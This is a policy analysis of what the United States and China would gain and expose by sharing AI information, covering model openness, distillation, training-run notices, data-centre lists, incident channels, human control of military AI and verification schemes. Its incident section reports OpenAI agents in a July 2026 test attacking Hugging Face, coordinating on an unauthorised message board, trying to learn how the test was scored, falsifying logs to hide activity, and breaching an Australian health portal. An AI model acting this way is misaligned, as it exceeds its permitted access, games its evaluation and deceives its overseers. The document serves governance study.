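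Access to these sources is narrowing. The requests that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online, and they didn't cite individual documents because the documents were sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check the findings. The requests may have disappeared for routine reasons. But in 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, cut foreign subscribers off from some of its collections. The Wall Street Journal reported that spring that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, had helped provoke a wider campaign to restrict data. If so, analysts who publish what they find in Chinese open sources also help to close those sources. The United States still posts its unclassified military requests and contract awards on public websites, where Chinese analysts can read them.

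### Row by row

| | United States | China | Is the United States more open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Leading laboratories keep their best models closed; Meta and IBM have released some | Most laboratories release weights, but ByteDance and the newest flagship Qwen are closed | No |
| Training methods | Little on architecture or data since 2023 | Architecture and many methods public; data and training code secret | No |
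| Test results | Detailed system cards, hard to repeat | Ability scores, little on dangerous uses | Yes |
| Compute | Few figures for flagship models, but many sites are easy to find | Some figures for training runs, but few sites are easy to find | Partly |
| Incidents | Some companies publish detailed accounts, sometimes months late | Companies report to the state; outsiders find some cases | Yes |
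| Military programmes | Budgets, suppliers and requests public; performance and use in operations mostly secret | Thousands of requests public until recently; adoption and performance unknown | Yes, but by less than many assume |
| Rules for military use | Pentagon directive and company policies public; little on how officers apply them | General principles in statements for foreign governments; little on the PLA's own rules | Yes |

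American laboratories publish heavily about tests and incidents but don't release the models themselves. Chinese rivals can read at length about what Mythos did in a laboratory but can't examine the model. Moonshot lets rivals examine Kimi K3 itself but has published little about what might go wrong with it. Each country discloses something the other withholds, so the argument that the more open country has already disclosed everything doesn't apply neatly to either.

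Chinese military work is opaque on the facts that would matter most in a war, such as which systems the PLA has adopted and how well they perform. The United States also keeps most of these facts about its own forces secret. It is more open than China mainly about its written rules, its budgets and the public arguments over them. This openness is of some use to a rival, who can see how American commanders are supposed to behave.

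The first two rows are the most likely to change. If Beijing finishes its export rules and refuses licences for its best models, or if Chinese companies decide they can earn more by closing their models, China will become the more closed country in civil AI as well. Foreign governments would then lose their best source on Chinese models, and a Chinese offer to describe those models would be worth more.

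## What each side would gain and expose in specific AI disclosures

Learning where a rival keeps its missiles doesn't help a government build better ones, but learning how a rival trained or tested an AI model may let it do the same within months. The leader in AI therefore also takes a risk by disclosing, because it may help its rival catch up. Eisenhower could offer Moscow a blueprint of every American base in 1955 because he was withholding the designs of the bombs. Much of the information people want the United States and China to share about AI is more like a bomb design than the location of a base.

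### Knowledge that a rival can copy

The nearest nuclear parallel is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, says that Washington shared this technology with the Soviet Union to make an accidental or rogue launch less likely. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, so Washington exposed little by sharing it. But American officials refused to share it with Pakistan because they feared better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

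AI safety tools are harder to share than locks on nuclear weapons, because many of them can also make AI more capable. Developers improve chatbots by having people rate their answers, and RAND notes that the same training could teach a model Communist Party ideology. A developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Researchers who study the inner workings of models to try to prove them safe have in a few cases found ways to make models more efficient, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

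RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably find most of these methods sooner or later. If so, disclosure shortens the leader's advantage only by the time it saves them. Telling a Chinese laboratory about a method it would have needed eight months to work out shortens the lead in that area by up to eight months, but the loss is almost nothing if the laboratory would have needed only two weeks. RAND thinks that even a lead of months could matter, especially if progress speeds up, but nobody knows how much difference a month would make.

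Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, which means asking it questions and training a weaker model on its answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models this way since late 2024. They said the Chinese government probably knew.

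IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first disclosure about distillation, in February, covered more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation. These figures come from companies that distillation harms. Nobody has published server logs or account records to support the newest claim, that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models on GPT-6 Astra.

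Chinese documents provide better evidence that distillation is common. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and recruitment notices, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. But Reuters noted that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power. The American agencies went further and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

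An American company that sells access to a model therefore already discloses something about it to every customer. A developer who sends the model millions of questions can probably get more useful information from its answers than a diplomat would from a summary of test results. The companies can make this harder, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Still, the dispute gives Washington a reason to withhold anything detailed enough to train on.

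### Notice of large training runs

An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, considers a hypothetical agreement between Washington and Beijing to declare any AI training run above a set amount of compute before it starts. It assumes that both governments care more about avoiding surprise than about achieving it. Satellites can't provide the same warning, because a training run looks much like ordinary computing from above.

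Beijing would learn how much compute goes into the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the companies no longer disclose. Washington would learn which Chinese sites were training and when. It would learn less about compute, because some Chinese developers already publish the figure once a model is finished.

Who sends the notices depends on the threshold. If the two countries chose 10²⁶ operations, the figure in China's draft export rules, nearly all the notices would probably come from American companies, because no Chinese model released by October seems to have reached that level. A threshold of 10²⁵ would also cover the largest Chinese runs.

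The size of the data centres also affects the value of advance notice. Suppose every chip at a site worked on one model, at the 35 per cent efficiency assumed in the earlier satellite example. Colossus 2 in Memphis could then perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days, while Huawei's site at Horinger would need about 41 days. Beijing would have far less time to spot such a run in the United States than Washington would have to spot one in China, so advance notice is more useful to Beijing.

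Both countries would also expose information about their AI programs. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might need to see chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. The War on the Rocks article warns that the monitor could then learn how fast a country can assemble compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even the notices alone would show over time how often a laboratory starts a new model.

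The leading country also has reason to hesitate because advance warning reduces the advantage of being first. According to the same article, a leader that expects a small lead to become permanent has no incentive to take part. A leader that expects its rival to catch up anyway might accept, since it will soon want the warnings itself.

### Lists of data centres

A list of American data centres would give Beijing little information beyond what is in permits and Epoch AI's database. Washington would learn more from a Chinese list because few Chinese sites are on public maps, though American intelligence agencies presumably know of many that aren't.

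A list of sites would be most useful for those too small to find easily. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check and enforce AI agreements, puts the size that outsiders can detect at 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from a single study, which showed that sites of that size can be detected but did not establish how small a site must be to escape notice. Researchers have also done little work on deliberate concealment.

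A site of that size using Huawei's chips would draw about 21 megawatts and need roughly 11 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. One such hidden site would probably not worry Washington much, but ten could do the same work in about a month if their owner could link them well enough.

Declaring the location of a large data centre would harm China as little as declaring the location of a missile silo, but declaring the chips inside could harm it much more. By one estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip limits again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China had to list its chips, it would either show American investigators where to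 look for smuggled ones or break the agreement from the start by submitting a false list.

China could avoid this by declaring only how much electricity each site uses. Washington would then still have to guess which chips were inside.

### Test methods and results

A test result describes what a model did, for example that it broke into 30 of 100 practice computers. The method consists of the 100 computers and the program that marks each attempt. A developer that receives the method can run its own model through thousands of attempts, mark them with the program, and adjust the model towards whatever worked. This trains the model in the ability the test was designed to detect, and the test is no longer a good one because the model has practised on it.

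American companies already publish many of their test results in system cards, so Beijing would gain mostly the methods behind them. Washington can download most Chinese models and test them itself. It would learn more from results for the models that Chinese companies keep closed, and from Chinese developers' findings from tests for dangerous abilities, which they seldom publish.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says he thinks the two countries can manage the risk. He gives the example of a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and says Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. He suggests that if officials think technical exchanges are too risky, they could discuss general approaches to testing instead. RAND prefers to avoid technical matters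 and discuss risk-management procedures, incident reporting and "red lines" at which a model's abilities should cause alarm.

Nobody can measure safety or ability precisely enough to apply Sheehan's percentages, but his reasoning is persuasive for accidents that would cross borders. If a Chinese model helped someone make a new pathogen, Americans would catch the disease too. His reasoning is less persuasive for tools that make a model more reliable in general. RAND warns that the PLA might be more willing to put a more controllable model into weapons, where it could still fail and start a crisis.

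Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from how China regulates AI, without copying its censorship. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models. Sheehan adds that the American lead in safety research may not last.

### Incident notices and the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much an official notice might add to what companies publish. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and the full reports appeared on 26 August.

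On 16 July, Washington could have told Beijing little more than Hugging Face was telling everyone. It could not have named OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI didn't yet know they were involved. A notice on 20 July could have named them, at most 37 days before the full reports appeared. It would have lacked much of what METR later found, including that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

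The first notice might also have been wrong, because the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. So the official notice would have told Beijing one important fact a few weeks early, and everything else was publicly available by the end of August.

Disclosure would have been worth much more if the agents had broken into Alibaba. Chinese engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from American computers, and officials might well have suspected the US government. A quick message saying that a company had lost control of a test would have given them information they couldn't get on their own. They might not have believed it, but they could have compared it with their own records of the attack and asked for the agents' addresses.

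The governments would still have to decide which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. The Hugging Face attack would meet that standard. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital, and the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which Triolo's trigger wouldn't cover because the breach happened outside both countries.

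Washington stands to gain more than Beijing from incident notices, because Chinese companies report to the state and foreigners might not know about an incident until Beijing notified them. But Washington couldn't tell whether Beijing had left out an incident unless the victim was outside China. Triolo also said both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents to them, or they would have nothing to pass on.

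A notice can expose an unfixed flaw, which the receiver could exploit on other computers. It can also reveal what an unreleased model can do. The two governments could reduce these risks by first sending only the basic facts, such as whose agents were responsible and whether they were still running, and withholding the technical details until engineers had fixed the flaw.

### Rules that keep humans in military decisions

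A country that makes a general promise to keep humans in charge exposes almost nothing, and its rival learns very little. The United States and China agreed in 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Beijing can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, while Washington has read China's general principles but knows little about the PLA's own rules.

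Detailed rules would be more informative, but also more useful to an enemy. Suppose a navy disclosed that its ships may not fire at an incoming missile until an officer approves, which takes 30 seconds. A missile flying at a kilometre a second covers 30 kilometres in that time, so an attacker would know how to leave the officer too little time. Commanders on either side would probably refuse to disclose such a rule.

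Even an accurately disclosed rule might not describe what happens in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies, and that commanders under pressure might come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An officer could approve every recommendation within two seconds and still comply with a rule that requires human involvement.

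Neither country could easily check the other's compliance. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is fairly hopeful about checking some uses of AI in data centres, but argues that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political challenges.

### The five disclosures compared

The table shows roughly what each disclosure would add to what the receiver already knows. These judgements are based on public evidence, and an intelligence agency would know enough to change some of them.

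| Disclosure | What Washington would gain | What Beijing would gain | What the United States would expose | What China would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Which Chinese sites are training, and when | The compute behind American flagship models, and warning of very fast runs | The pace of its companies, and some of the advantage of being first | How fast it can assemble scarce chips, and which sites do military work |
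| Lists of data centres | Sites, owners and users missing from public maps | Little that permits don't show | Little, apart from secret government sites | Little about location, but possibly smuggled chips |
| Test methods and results | Results for closed models, and experience of regulation | Methods behind results it has already read | Tests that a rival could train on | Gaps in its safeguards |
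| Incident notices | Accidents that companies report only to the state | Faster news, and an official account of who was responsible | Unrepaired flaws, and abilities of unreleased models | The same, plus failures it might have kept quiet |
| Rules for military decisions | PLA rules, if it could believe them | Little beyond the Pentagon's directive | Where human approval slows its forces | The same |

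The United States would gain most from disclosures about data centres and incidents, even though it has the better satellites. This is because American companies and counties already publish much of what an agreement would require, and China doesn't. China would gain most from notices of training runs and from disclosure of test methods, areas where American companies keep secrets.

An equal exchange within one row would therefore usually favour one side, so the two governments might do better to trade across rows. For example, Washington could offer advance notice of its largest runs in return for a list of Chinese data centres. China would still have to decide whether to reveal the chips.

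### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The agreements cover only the last three rows, and only loosely. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit in Beijing, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, in texts quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's term, and the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The two countries promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for incidents.

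Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require notice or what kind of notice each side would give. Lonergan points out that the arrangements would not restrain AI development in either country and have no means of enforcement or verification, so she regards them as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had described the aim in September as "moving from opaque to more transparency". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he went further, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. "Best practices" could cover anything from a slide presentation to the tests themselves, and how much the United States would expose depends almost entirely on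 which he meant.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

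So the understanding gives each government very little new information. Bessent's word "major" also allows most of what the two armies are probably developing. A general could approve an attack by a hundred drones and let each one choose its own target, and a human would still have launched the operation.

The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) appeared on 3 December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again. The American and Chinese armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which disagreements within the American administration had slowed. Their regular talks have continued, with meetings on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

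The naval talks might be a useful model for AI. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both gain something practical. The paper proposes a body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. The September agreement promises a channel for notices, but the two governments haven't published definitions that show when they would use it.

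American officials are willing to talk while they are ahead. Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to put American best practices and values into AI and then spread them worldwide. From his point of view, China copying American safety methods would be good, although he has also threatened sanctions over distillation.

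### Checking without seeing everything

A state can make its weapons easier to see from orbit, for example by opening silo doors. Morić and Korda call such measures "cooperative technical means" and suggest that an informal arrangement might attract states that would not sign a treaty, possibly including China.

Two governments could try something similar with data centres. The owner could leave its cooling equipment uncovered, or shut a site down for an agreed day while the other side observed it with infrared satellites. The other side could then confirm that the site had paused when its owner said it would, without learning anything about the models inside. It couldn't tell what the site did on other days.

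Cryptography may offer a way to check the work itself. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes techniques that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that it used the right program and the right data. The other side sees only the answer, such as that no training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that could work before such proofs are ready. Devices on a data centre's network cables would record the traffic between machines. The owner would hand over a short code calculated from these records, which would no longer match if anyone changed the records later. Checkers would then pick some records at random and examine them on computers with no outside connection.

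Random sampling makes this practical. If the owner has falsified one record in 100, a checker who samples 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the owner has falsified only one in 1,000, the checker needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance. A large secret training run would keep many machines busy for days, so its owner would have to falsify many records and would be easier to catch.

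The Oxford Martin School describes a scheme that would add a data centre, checked by both countries, where they could run the calculations without showing each other the data. But *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may arise before the engineering reaches its limits. It also leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

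Some Chinese and Western researchers are working on these questions together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn aims such as safe development into checkable claims. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they say vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The researchers can't commit either government, but China has often objected to inspections, and a joint paper makes it somewhat easier for officials on both sides to raise the subject.

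Dong Ting makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dong asks scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent checks could protect model weights and trade secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also concludes that developers' reports on their own systems can't replace outside checks.

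### Better monitoring and better spying

Jane Vaynman's 2021 article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* gives reasons to doubt that new technology will solve the problem. She asks whether a state can use a new monitoring tool without the other side's consent, whether it can prove that the tool collects only what the two agreed, and whether new technology makes hiding easier. Better satellites make agreements easier, because a rival that uses them to check compliance learns nothing it couldn't have photographed without an agreement. If technology makes hiding easier, states need more intrusive checks, which expose more.

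A country with a monitoring device inside one of its buildings will want proof that the device records only the agreed data. To prove this, the other country may have to reveal how the device works, which may also be secret. Sha Zukang's demand for verifiable evidence in the test-ban talks would have created a similar problem for the United States.

The War on the Rocks article argues that AI makes this worse. It says an inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but that it is still conjecture whether anyone could guarantee this against a hostile state. A rival could also combine harmless-looking facts, such as the dates of training runs, with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out a laboratory's plans, and it could store the data until it had better AI to analyse it.

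Every monitoring agreement therefore leaves some uncertainty, and governments must decide how much to accept. The same article gives the example of the 1963 test-ban talks, when seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

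Many Americans are more afraid that China has a secret programme ahead of theirs. Network devices and cryptographic proofs would not settle this, because they show only what happens on the machines they cover. A list of data centres would help only if someone could check that it was complete. Ten hidden sites of the size described earlier would hold the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, while ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at 1.8 to 4.8 million. The width of that range is 30 times the hidden programme's compute, so counting chips could not rule the programme out. A programme that small would still have only about 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2. Any lead over the Americans would have to come mainly from better methods, which a list of data centres wouldn't reveal either.

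Sheehan suggests that specialists from both countries talk. He argues that when two governments know nothing about each other's precautions, each assumes that the other is taking none. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but a long discussion often shows whether the other side has given it serious thought. He accepts that this doesn't guarantee action. Such talks could also increase the fear of a hidden lead, since a Chinese scientist who explained in detail how a model might escape its operators' control might have learned this from a model that no foreigner had seen.
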